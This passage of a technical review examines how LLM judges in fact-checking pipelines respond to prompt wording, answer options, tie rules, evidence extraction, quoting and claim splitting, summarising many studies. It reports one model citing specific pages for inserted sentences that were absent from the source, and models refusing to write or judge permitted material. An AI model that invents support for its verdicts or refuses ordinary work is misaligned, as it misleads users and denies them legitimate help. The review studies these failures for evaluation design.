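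Jeffries had two judges check each of 46 false answers that assistants had written after reading such output. The judges came from different vendors than the assistant. Jeffries asked them either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct, and showed them either the tool's output alone or the output plus verified facts that the assistant had lacked. The table shows how often the judges accepted a false answer, out of 92 verdicts.

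| Question | Tool output only | Output plus facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 88 (96%) | 56 (61%) |
| Is it correct? | 90 (98%) | 0 |

Asking about correctness made no difference when the judges had only the tool's output, because nothing in the output revealed the mistake. Adding the facts helped under both questions, but the judges used them every time only when asked about correctness. Testing the two questions on the tool output alone would therefore have shown no effect of wording.

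The 61% is hard to call an error rate because, as Jeffries points out, a judge asked about support may be right to ignore facts from outside the tool's output. The two questions also differed by more than a word, since "correct" meant that the answer had a factual basis and that no available information contradicted or undermined it. That definition made the outside facts relevant to the question about correctness.

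Another test by Jeffries suggests that it matters whether the facts appear in the text that the question asks about. Three judges each assessed the same 30 prewritten false answers, which involved incomplete searches, cut-off result lists or estimated page numbers. The prompt asked only whether the tool's output supported the answer. All three judges accepted all 30 answers when the output omitted the tool's limits, and rejected all 30 when it stated them. However, these answers were different from the 46 above, and the clearer output sometimes also included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent.

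Clearer output reduced acceptances much less for a fourth kind of mistake, where the answer gave a document's number as the number of a scanned page. The three judges gave 30 verdicts on ten such answers, and acceptances fell from 18 to 14.

The 46 answers show that judges capable of rejecting a false answer can accept it when the question changes or they have less evidence. Jeffries chose the answers from known failures in one system, so they don't establish how often this happens elsewhere. Because all of them were false, we also don't know how often the judges would reject true answers, and a judge that rejected everything once it saw extra facts would also have accepted none. Even for similar answers, the true acceptance rate might not be zero. The 95% interval extends to 7.7%, counting each answer once because the two verdicts on it are not independent.

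### Do judges tend to say yes?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and many people believe language models do too. For example, the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges were very lenient about feedback on students' faulty programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, the criterion c would be about +1.2, a strong bias against flagging feedback as invalid.

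An experiment has to reverse the question to distinguish leniency from a preference for the word "yes". A judge that favours "yes" will pass too many claims when asked "Is this claim supported?" and flag too many when asked "Is this claim false?" A lenient judge will pass too many in both cases.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of question wording on five models using questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions were yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the claim. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

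Braun's counts can also be read as the share of English answers that rejected the first option, for instance by calling a clause void, answering "no" to "Is it valid?" or answering "yes" to "Do you disagree?" The table gives these shares.

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
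| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

Both rewordings made all five models reject the first option more often. GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time when the question was neutral, so with the same verdicts it would have answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" 63% of the time. It did so only 43% of the time, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral verdicts implied. The results therefore look more like a tendency to reject the proposed option than a tendency to say "no". The neutral question always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first item may have inflated how often the models chose it.

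Under either reading, the shift was at least partly a change in the models' threshold for accepting a claim. When Braun replaced the neutral choice with "Is it…?", all five models made more correct rejections and more incorrect ones. The effect on accuracy depended on whether a model had previously tended to accept false claims or reject true ones.

A larger test found no consistent lean towards "yes" or "no" across models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". They compared accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" with accuracy on those whose right answer was "no". By this measure, 15 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", some only slightly. Of the nine models that beat chance on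 both kinds of question, seven leaned towards "no". These were logic puzzles, and the researchers switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a given model may lean differently when it checks facts.

Accuracy also depended on how the question expressed a negative. It averaged 71% for "Is it true that…?" and 58% for "Is it false that…?" It was 34% for questions beginning "Is it not correct…" or "Is it not valid…", against 52% for the same questions with "incorrect" or "invalid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 24% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 85% of those with "not". English speakers often use "Is it not…?" to invite agreement, so a "yes" can mean either that the claim is correct or that it isn't. This makes the wording a poor choice for a judge's prompt.

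A biased model may prefer the word "yes", the option printed first, or the verdict that "yes" stands for, and reversing the question doesn't show which. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models and twenty moral dilemmas. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias when the question was reversed, but only because opposing effects hid a strong preference for one verdict. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to factual claims.

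### Slanted prompts in a fact-checking pipeline

A loaded question can also appear in a pipeline before the verdict stage. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system in which a model first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. The system then searches for real documents that resemble these articles and bases its verdict on what it finds. For 500 claims, the researchers asked the model for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides.

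The prompt's slant greatly changed which documents were retrieved. Only 42% of the documents retrieved with either the supporting or the refuting prompt were retrieved with both. The verdicts changed much less. Compared with the original system, the supporting prompt raised the share of claims labelled "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share labelled "refuted" by the same amount. With the other two prompts, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

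This is reassuring about the search step, but it is only weak evidence about slanted verdict questions, because the final step was the same in every condition. The figures are also net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions would cancel out.

The supporting prompt was also weaker than intended. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with 2 for the refuting prompt. A system that asks for arguments on both sides can therefore end up with fewer arguments for one side.

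### Answer options, worked examples and ties

The verdicts that a prompt allows affect how a judge handles doubtful cases. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether AI answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Human experts had labelled 711 answers as only partly consistent, but the models had to choose between "aligned" and "misaligned". GPT-4o mini called 62.3% of these answers misaligned, while Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, called 90.8% of them aligned. With only two options, the verdict on a partly consistent answer depended on the judge's threshold. A third option would let a pipeline send such answers to a person.

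Raad and colleagues also added four worked examples to the prompt, two for each label. One example of each label was a borderline case, which showed the judge where the boundary between the labels was. The table covers the answers the experts clearly labelled and counts "misaligned" as a flag. The values of d' and c are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
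|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.49 → 2.50 | −0.03 → +0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.28 → 2.41 | +0.22 → +0.32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.30 → 2.28 | +0.34 → +0.42 |
| Fanar | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.72 → 1.81 | +1.51 → +1.02 |

Fanar's recall rose by almost 20 points, but its discrimination barely changed. The worked examples mostly made Fanar, which had been very lenient, less lenient, and they made the other three judges slightly more lenient. Fanar's figures are less certain because it refused to judge many of the answers, and not always the same ones. Worked examples, like a warning that clean items are common, can set a judge's threshold, and their effect depends on how lenient the judge was to begin with.

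When a pipeline asks a judge several times and takes a vote, its rule for ties also acts as a threshold. Suppose a judge flags a false claim 70% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time, and the pipeline makes four independent calls. If a 2–2 tie passes the claim, recall is 65% and the false-alarm rate is 3%. If a tie flags the claim, the same verdicts give a recall of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 18%.

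Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show how much the rule for handling ties can affect a research finding. Their judges chose the better of two answers by four votes, balanced across the order of presentation. One Qwen model produced more ties at a lower temperature, which makes output less random. Switching between giving no verdict on a tie and tossing a coin was enough to change the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. A coin toss turns half of the ties into correct answers, so ties must have risen by about 20 percentage points.

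### How much does harmless rewording change?

All these comparisons need a baseline, because a judge may change its verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 judges. In the factual part of the test, the judges assessed 250 statements from memory, without any evidence. One prompt asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another asked whether it was accurate, and both required a yes or no.

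Each judge also received identical prompts twice, since it might contradict itself even when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points on average, or about one statement in 18. The drop ranged from about 1 point for Gemma-4-31B to 14 points for Magistral Small. The average excludes one judge that contradicted itself too often for a fair comparison. The test included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired prompts meant the same thing.

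The number of answer options mattered more than the subject. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the question lowered agreement by 18.1 points. When the researchers grouped the same ratings into high and low, the drop was only 7.4 points, because many of the changes on the five-point scale were moves to a neighbouring score.

As with batching, changed verdicts do not necessarily mean lower accuracy, but these figures help readers judge the size of effects in experiments that use one wording per question. If two prompts produce different verdicts on 5% of claims, the difference may come from the wording alone rather than from what the prompts ask. The drop from 61% to zero in Jeffries's experiment is far too large to explain this way. Spurious effects are also easy to create by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark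 in which one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less stable.

Setting the temperature to zero can make a judge's verdicts depend more on the prompt's wording. When Feng and colleagues did this with the Qwen model, repeated calls with the same prompt almost always agreed, but the estimated effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. At a higher temperature, a judge close to its threshold gives mixed verdicts under every wording, while at zero it can consistently give one verdict under one wording and the opposite under another. Repeating a single prompt would therefore make the judge look reliable, and only a test with several wordings would reveal the disagreement.

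## Is it better to extract the evidence first or to compare directly?

Suppose a longer article about the Harwick footbridge contains this passage:

> In 2016 the council budgeted £2.4 million for the bridge. The final cost in 2019 was £4.2 million, and repairs in 2022 added £0.3 million.

An author model writes, "The bridge cost £2.4 million to build."

In direct comparison, the judge sees this claim and the article together. In evidence extraction, the judge first uses the article to answer the question "How much did the bridge cost to build?", ideally without seeing the claim. It should answer £4.2 million. A separate step then compares this answer with the author model's figure. For numbers and dates, an ordinary program can make the comparison.

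The two procedures can lead to different mistakes. A judge that has seen the claim may look for £2.4 million, find it in the article and pass the claim without noticing that the figure is the budget. A judge that hasn't seen the claim can't make that mistake, but it may pick the wrong passage, year or unit and return the budget or the repair bill.

Extraction errors usually cause false alarms. If the judge extracts a wrong value 5% of the time and the comparison step never fails, it will flag 5% of sound claims. It will pass a false claim only if the wrong value happens to match the false one. If that happens in one wrong extraction out of ten, the false-acceptance rate is 0.5%. With 950 sound claims and 50 false ones, the judge would raise about 48 false alarms and accept, on average, less than one false claim. Matches become more likely if the judge and the author model misread the source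 in the same way, for example by both mistaking the budget for the final cost.

Many pipelines combine the two approaches by showing the judge the claim and having it find the relevant passage before giving a verdict. The judge then has to look at the source, but it still knows what a supporting passage would say. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges tended to confirm a hypothesis suggested by the prompt. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a similar tendency in a number puzzle. Eleven models had to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers, and they often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of ones that might disprove it. Prompts designed to counter this raised the success rate from 42% to 56%. The puzzle involves no source text, so the result makes the same habit plausible in fact-checking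 but doesn't show that it occurs there.

### A judge that passed wrong dates it could extract

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested one model on both tasks with the same documents. The researchers were reviewing publications on planning policies that aim for a net gain in health, and one researcher had already copied data from the publications into a table. For ten of the publications, Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data itself and also reviewed the table. When the researchers then planted 39 errors in the table and had the model review it again, it caught 2.

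| Planted error | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date, ten documents | Called nine correct, caught one |
| Wrong type of policy objective, seven documents | Called all seven correct |
| Contents of two columns swapped | Did not notice |
| Contents of rows swapped | Did not notice |
| Four unrelated sentences inserted | Caught one, called three correct |

The model also gave page numbers for its approvals. It cited specific pages as the source of two of the inserted sentences, although neither was in the document.

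It accepted nine wrong years when reviewing the table, yet it extracted the correct year from all ten documents with both short and longer instructions. With the short instructions, it left out five titles but got every other title and every author right. With the longer instructions, it got every author, year and title right.

Leniency alone doesn't explain this. When the model reviewed the original table, before anyone had planted errors, it proposed 15 corrections to citation details and 38 additional excerpts. The researchers considered only 4 of the corrections and 8 of the excerpts potentially useful, and some of the corrections repeated dates already in the table. A lower threshold for flagging would probably have produced more unhelpful suggestions.

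However, much of the difference may come from the size of the tasks. The model extracted data from one document at a time, but reviewed the table with five documents, the review protocol and a long list of columns in the same prompt. The study also used a single model from 2024 and did not test whether repeated runs gave the same results.

Extraction worked much less well when the item had no short, definite answer. The model also had to copy out every passage about a policy's principles, strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The human reviewer had found 206 relevant excerpts, while the model found 26 with the short instructions and 47 with the longer ones. It put about a third of its excerpts under the wrong heading. A pipeline that checked the human table against these extractions would have flagged many correct entries.

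### Hiding the draft from the checker

The idea of extracting an answer without seeing the claim predates today's AI judges. Around 2020, researchers developed measures, such as QAGS, that used questions to check whether a summary was consistent with its source. One model wrote questions about the facts in the summary. Another answered each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and a program compared the answers. When answering from the source, the model did not see the summary. QAGS scores agreed with human judgements of consistency better than measures based on shared words did.

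Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used a similar method to have a model check its own draft. Llama 65B drafted an answer, wrote questions to test the facts in it, answered those questions and revised the draft. The researchers compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, one prompt produced both the questions and their answers, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, the model answered all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version also left out the draft but gave each question its own prompt.

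The table gives results for three tasks. Two asked for lists of names, one based on the database Wikidata and the other on Wikipedia categories, and the third asked for biographies. The biography score is the percentage of facts that an automatic checker found to be supported.

| Version | Correct names per Wikidata list | Wrong names per Wikidata list | Precision, Wikidata | Precision, Wikipedia | Biography score |
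|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, no checking | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

Both versions that hid the draft beat the joint version. The factored version used many more calls than the two-step version but did no better overall, which suggests that hiding the draft mattered more than giving each question its own call.

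The phrasing of the questions also mattered, but only when the model couldn't see the draft. In the factored version, precision on the Wikipedia lists was 22% with open questions, such as "Where was this person born?", and 19% with yes-or-no questions that contained the fact. In the joint version, precision was 15% with both kinds of question.

Part of the improvement came from greater strictness. If every name missing from the final list counts as flagged, the joint version flagged 67% of the wrong Wikidata names and 31% of the correct ones, while the two-step version flagged 77% and 36%. By the formulas in the opening section, d' rose from about 0.9 to 1.1. This small gain is uncertain because the drafts for all 56 questions contained only about 33 correct names.

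The largest gain on biographies came from adding a prompt that explicitly checked each new answer against the draft, which raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4. A pipeline can therefore lose much of the benefit of good extraction if it leaves the comparison implicit.

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model no source documents, so it answered the check questions from memory. Their results are evidence that a model tends to repeat a mistake it can see, but they did not test whether it reads a source better when it can't see the claim. Later work has extended the method. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers each check question from retrieved documents and searches again when its confidence is low. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models on examples in which the check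 answer does not depend on the first answer.

### How often does extraction pick the wrong passage?

In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) tested a search program that ranks the sentences of a scientific abstract by their similarity to a claim. The top-ranked sentence contained the right evidence for 56% of the 166 claims, and at least one of the top five did for 94%. A judge given only the top sentence would therefore lack the right evidence for 44% of the claims.

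This made the verdicts worse. A small model that compares pairs of sentences scored 0.57 on a form of F1 when it used only the top sentence, and 0.72 when it combined all five. The researchers tuned their settings on these same claims, and no version read the whole abstract, so the study can't show whether selecting sentences first is better than comparing directly.

A language model can also choose passages that are relevant but aren't good evidence. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) tests a system for checking whether cited papers support the claims that cite them. Its baseline judge read only the abstract. When a language model extracted passages from the full paper for a further check, overall F1 rose by 1.1 points, but the score for separating supported claims from all others fell. *DeepSciVerify* attributes this to the extractor, which found more possible evidence but included passages that were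 on topic without establishing the claim. Passages from a retrieval system gave more reliable results. All the versions with passages gave the judge more evidence than the baseline, so the gains may come from the full text rather than from extraction.

Either side of a comparison can be wrong, so a mismatch does not prove that the author model made a mistake. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) allowed for this when building a dataset from published papers. For each entry that a person had recorded, GPT-4 extracted the evidence and checked the numbers against the source paper. A person then settled every disagreement.

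### What a verbatim quote leaves unchecked

Some pipelines require the judge to copy the passage that supports its verdict. A program can then search the source for that quote. This check would have exposed the inserted sentences that Claude attributed to particular pages.

But a genuine quote can still mislead. A judge could support the false claim about the footbridge by quoting "£2.4 million for the bridge", which appears word for word in the article but leaves out "budgeted".

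*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often quotes fail to support the claims they accompany. Fourteen models used medical guidelines to answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, with a verbatim quote for every claim. The models were writing answers rather than judging them, but finding a quote that supports a claim is much the same task for a judge. One of the fourteen, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also decided whether the quotes supported the whole of each claim. On a sample, its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

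Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. When a quote didn't fully support a claim, it usually supported part of it but lacked a detail. Quotes almost never contradicted the claims. For example, one claim was that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quoted recommendation for aspirin didn't include a starting time. Less often, the claim overstated the strength of the guideline's recommendation or applied it to more people.

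Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the text the models had read. When a model searched those sections again, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A judge that looked only at the original quotes would have rejected 316 of the 560 claims that the guidelines supported, a false-alarm rate of 56%. The true rate may be lower, because the model doing the second search had seen the claim and was looking for support, so it may have read the guidelines too generously.

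Asking for quotes that supported every point of a claim helped most models but did not close the gap. A pipeline that requires quotes still needs to check separately whether they support the whole claim, and to look for more evidence when they don't.

### Answering the question before grading

When there is no source to extract from, a judge can work out its own answer and use it as the reference. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) on questions about maths, reasoning, business and finance. People first marked the answers of six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged these answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

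The table shows how agreement with the human marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, changed when the judge received its own answer. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers separated questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Marking one answer, judge was right | Marking one answer, judge was wrong | Choosing between two, judge was right | Choosing between two, judge was wrong |
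|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.13 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.21 | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.29 | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.09 |

When choosing between two answers, all five judges did better with their own answer to refer to if it was right, four of them by a wide margin. They did slightly worse if it was wrong. There was no such pattern when they marked a single answer, which is closer to checking a claim. Most of the changes there were small, and the intervals around the figures are wide.

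A correct reference written by a person helped every judge on both tasks. With such a reference, the small Qwen model agreed with the human marks on single answers more often than GPT-4o did with its own answers as references (0.63 against 0.52). Having a person write the reference didn't seem to matter much, because GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked about as well.

The researchers also tried references they had edited to be wrong. As in the footbridge example, these produced few false acceptances and very many false alarms. References taken from unrelated questions did much less harm, presumably because the judges could tell they were irrelevant. An incomplete reference can also cause false alarms. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges relying only on a reference gave low scores to correct answers that the reference left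 out.

Answering first is riskier when a model judges its own output, because a judge that repeats its original mistake will take the match as confirmation. The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves.

### When the judge already knows a different answer

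Extracting the evidence correctly doesn't help if the judge then ignores it. In the swapped-reference tests from the previous section, GPT-4o often rejected an answer that matched its reference when the reference contradicted what the model had learned in training. Lee and colleagues also found that this problem was worse when the reference named a famous person instead of an obscure one, and milder for facts that change quickly. A judge may therefore be least likely to follow a source on well-known, stable facts, where it is most confident.

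Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the problem on all four sets of questions but did not remove it. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the accuracy gap between original and swapped references on all four sets when the swapped reference was plausible, but widened it on three of the four when the swapped reference was a random name or term. On science questions with random swaps, the gap grew from 48.7 points to 66.2. The extra steps seem to have given the model more opportunity to reason from its own knowledge.

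It is not certain that newer models avoid this bias. *Task Matters* warns that it may grow in stronger models, but its evidence is GPT-5.2's performance on a task other than grading. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge, and it lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. This is better evidence about judging, but it covers only short answers.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake of trusting the reference too much. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites earlier research in which models marking physics answers often deferred to a supplied solution instead of checking the physics. This is a fault when the judge is deciding whether an answer is correct, but not when it is deciding whether the answer matches the source.

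A judge's own knowledge can also hide problems with the evidence. Bakke and Heggelund found that slanted searches changed the retrieved documents far more than the verdicts. Their model also reached a conclusion on about half of the claims when given no evidence, so the stable verdicts may partly come from the model's memory. A model asked to extract a value may likewise supply one from memory. Requiring a quote guards against this, and having a program compare the two values prevents the judge from overruling the source at the last step.

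### How direct is the evidence?

None of these experiments kept the judge, claims and sources the same and changed only whether the judge extracted the evidence before comparing. Among those with real documents, the review of the planning table comes closest, but its two tasks differed greatly in size. Comparing the joint and two-step versions of Chain-of-Verification better isolates the effect of hiding the draft, but the model had no documents to read.

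Most of the comparisons also changed the amount of computation. The two-step version used one more model call than the joint version. The factored version used one call per question, and the explicit comparison added another call per question. A judge that answers before grading generates an extra answer and then reads a longer prompt that includes it. The passage checks in *DeepSciVerify* added both a stage and more text. Any of these changes might help by letting the model reason more, regardless of the order of the steps.

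For dates, amounts and names, extracting the evidence first with the claim hidden is still a reasonable choice, because models can often find such values and a program can compare them. There is much less reason to expect it to help with claims that depend on interpretation or on several passages. A fair test would include direct comparison, extraction with the claim visible and extraction with the claim hidden, using the same number of calls and a similar number of tokens for each. It would also need to record extraction errors separately from comparison errors, because they need different fixes.

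## When does splitting a text into small claims help the verdict?

Extracting a value from a source is easiest when the claim contains a single date, amount or name. Most sentences contain several facts, so many pipelines use decomposed judging, which splits a text into small claims before checking them.

Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the text, because the judge may see it on its own. In the footbridge summary, for example, claim extraction turns "It cost £2.4 million" into "The Harwick footbridge cost £2.4 million", a step called decontextualisation. If there is no fixed source, the pipeline next searches for evidence about each claim (retrieval). The judge then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The last step, aggregation, combines the verdicts into one result.

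FActScore made this procedure popular in 2023. It splits biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", checks each fact against Wikipedia and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that SAFE uses a separate prompt for decontextualisation, then writes five search queries per claim, refining them as results come in. Even a short text can require many comparisons. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a FActScore biography of 110–150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

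FActScore and SAFE were built to score models that write text, so a percentage was enough. A pipeline that has to pass or reject a text must combine the verdicts on its claims into one, and the rule for combining them can change the errors as much as the judge does.

### When one bad claim fails the text

As the opening section showed, a judge that is mostly right about single claims can still fail many sound texts if one flagged claim is enough to fail a text. With n sound claims, a false-alarm rate of f per claim and independent mistakes, the chance that a sound text fails is:

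1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly flags 3% of sound claims and a single flagged claim fails the whole text, a sound text with 20 claims has a 46% chance of failing, assuming the errors are independent. For biographies with 26 to 41 facts, the chance is 55% to 71%. To fail only 10% of sound 20-claim texts, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of sound claims.

The rule also raises recall for whole texts. If one of the 20 claims is false and the judge catches false claims 80% of the time, the text fails 89% of the time. The extra nine percentage points come from cases where the judge misses the false claim but flags a true one, so the text fails for the wrong reason.

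Another option is to fail the text only if the share of flagged claims exceeds a cut-off. The table compares three cut-offs for the same judge and 20 claims.

| Text fails if the judge flags | Sound text fails | Text with one false claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim | 46% | 89% |
| At least two claims | 12% | 37% |
| At least three claims | 2% | 9% |

Averaging keeps false alarms from accumulating, but it hides isolated errors. The three-claim cut-off, which requires 90% of the claims to pass, would still reject 96% of texts with five false claims. It suits a pipeline meant to find generally unreliable texts, but is a poor choice where a single error, such as a wrong drug dose, matters.

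A judge's mistakes on claims in the same text are often correlated, because one bad search can affect several claims. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 21% of the sound claims in one text out of ten, and 1% in the rest. Its average false-alarm rate is still 3%, but the chance that a sound 20-claim text fails is 26%, compared with 46% if the mistakes were independent, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer texts. If the judge always flagged either every claim in a text or none, the chance would be 3%. Clustering doesn't change the average score over many texts, but it makes the score of any one text less reliable.

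### Whole texts against split texts

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested how splitting a text affects the final verdict. The texts were single sentences from Wikipedia (the WICE dataset), political claims, ChatGPT answers (FELM) and much longer answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The judges were AlignScore (a small specialised model), Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4o mini. Each judge assessed the texts whole and in versions split using three sets of instructions, including FActScore's.

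The table shows results for whole texts and for FActScore's splits. The recall and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures, with "unsupported" counted as a flag.

| Texts | Judge | Average claims per text | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 1 → 3.9 | 63% → 66% | 53% → 52% | 54.8% → 56.9% |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 1 → 3.9 | 87% → 89% | 27% → 47% | 80.0% → 71.1% |
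| FELM | MiniCheck | 1 → 8.7 | 75% → 32% | 62% → 19% | 56.8% → 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 1 → 8.7 | 52% → 68% | 21% → 53% | 65.3% → 57.9% |
| Bing Chat | MiniCheck | 1 → 57.6 | 81% → 14% | 77% → 13% | 52.2% → 50.7% |
| Bing Chat | GPT-4o mini | 1 → 57.6 | 26% → 82% | 16% → 83% | 54.6% → 49.6% |

On WICE, splitting texts into small claims helped AlignScore slightly and hurt MiniCheck a lot. MiniCheck's false-alarm rate rose by 20 points while its recall rose by only two, and its sensitivity (d') fell from 1.74 to 1.31.

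The FELM results show why the choice of score matters. Splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48 to 68, which Hu and colleagues count as a substantial improvement. But balanced accuracy barely changed, and d' went only from 0.39 to 0.40. Splitting had made MiniCheck far more lenient, which raised F1 because "supported" was the positive class.

When the Bing Chat answers were split into small claims, GPT-4o mini went from passing most texts to failing most, and MiniCheck went from failing most to passing most. Neither did much better than chance with or without splitting.

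The way the pipeline combined scores may explain part of this contrast. MiniCheck scored a text against each search result separately and kept the highest score. A whole answer could therefore pass only if a single result supported all of it, while a small claim needed a result to support just that claim.

Aggregation may also have contributed. The judges gave each claim a score between 0 and 1, and a text passed if the harmonic mean of its scores was above 0.5. This kind of average gives extra weight to low scores. If every other claim scores 1, one claim with score s fails the text only when:

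s ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

A score of 0.2 is low enough to fail a text with four claims, but with 58 claims the score has to be below about 0.017. The same rule is therefore strict when a judge's scores are close to 0 or 1, and lenient when the judge gives doubtful claims middling scores.

The study can't isolate the effect of splitting on the judge, because splitting also changed the evidence. The pipeline ran a new search for every claim.

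Hu and colleagues also varied the number of claims directly. They built texts of one to nine sentences from the Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into an exact number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the number of claims below the number of sentences in longer texts. However, the FELM results show that a rise in F1 can come from a change of threshold alone.

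### How a split can change the meaning

Hu and colleagues found four kinds of splitting error in texts that a judge got right when it checked them whole but wrong after they were split. The first is leaving out context. According to one sentence, France cancelled 183 visas and deported 118 people because a politician had criticized the French president. The split kept the cancellations and deportations but dropped the reason, so a judge could pass both claims even if the reason was false.

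Ambiguity is more likely to cause false alarms. The claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" doesn't identify the bacterium, so a search may find nothing useful. Splitting too finely adds needless claims, such as "I am an AI language model", each of which could cause another false alarm. Splitting can also change the meaning. One sentence falsely credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but splitting it produced claims that they had not founded either. A judge would correctly accept these claims, and the pipeline would then accept a false text.

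FActScore's instructions, which call for the smallest possible facts, more often split text too finely. The instructions for VeriScore, a later system, call only for checkable claims and more often produced claims that lacked context. These comparisons rely on GPT-4o to classify the errors, and it agreed with people on 83 of 100 examples.

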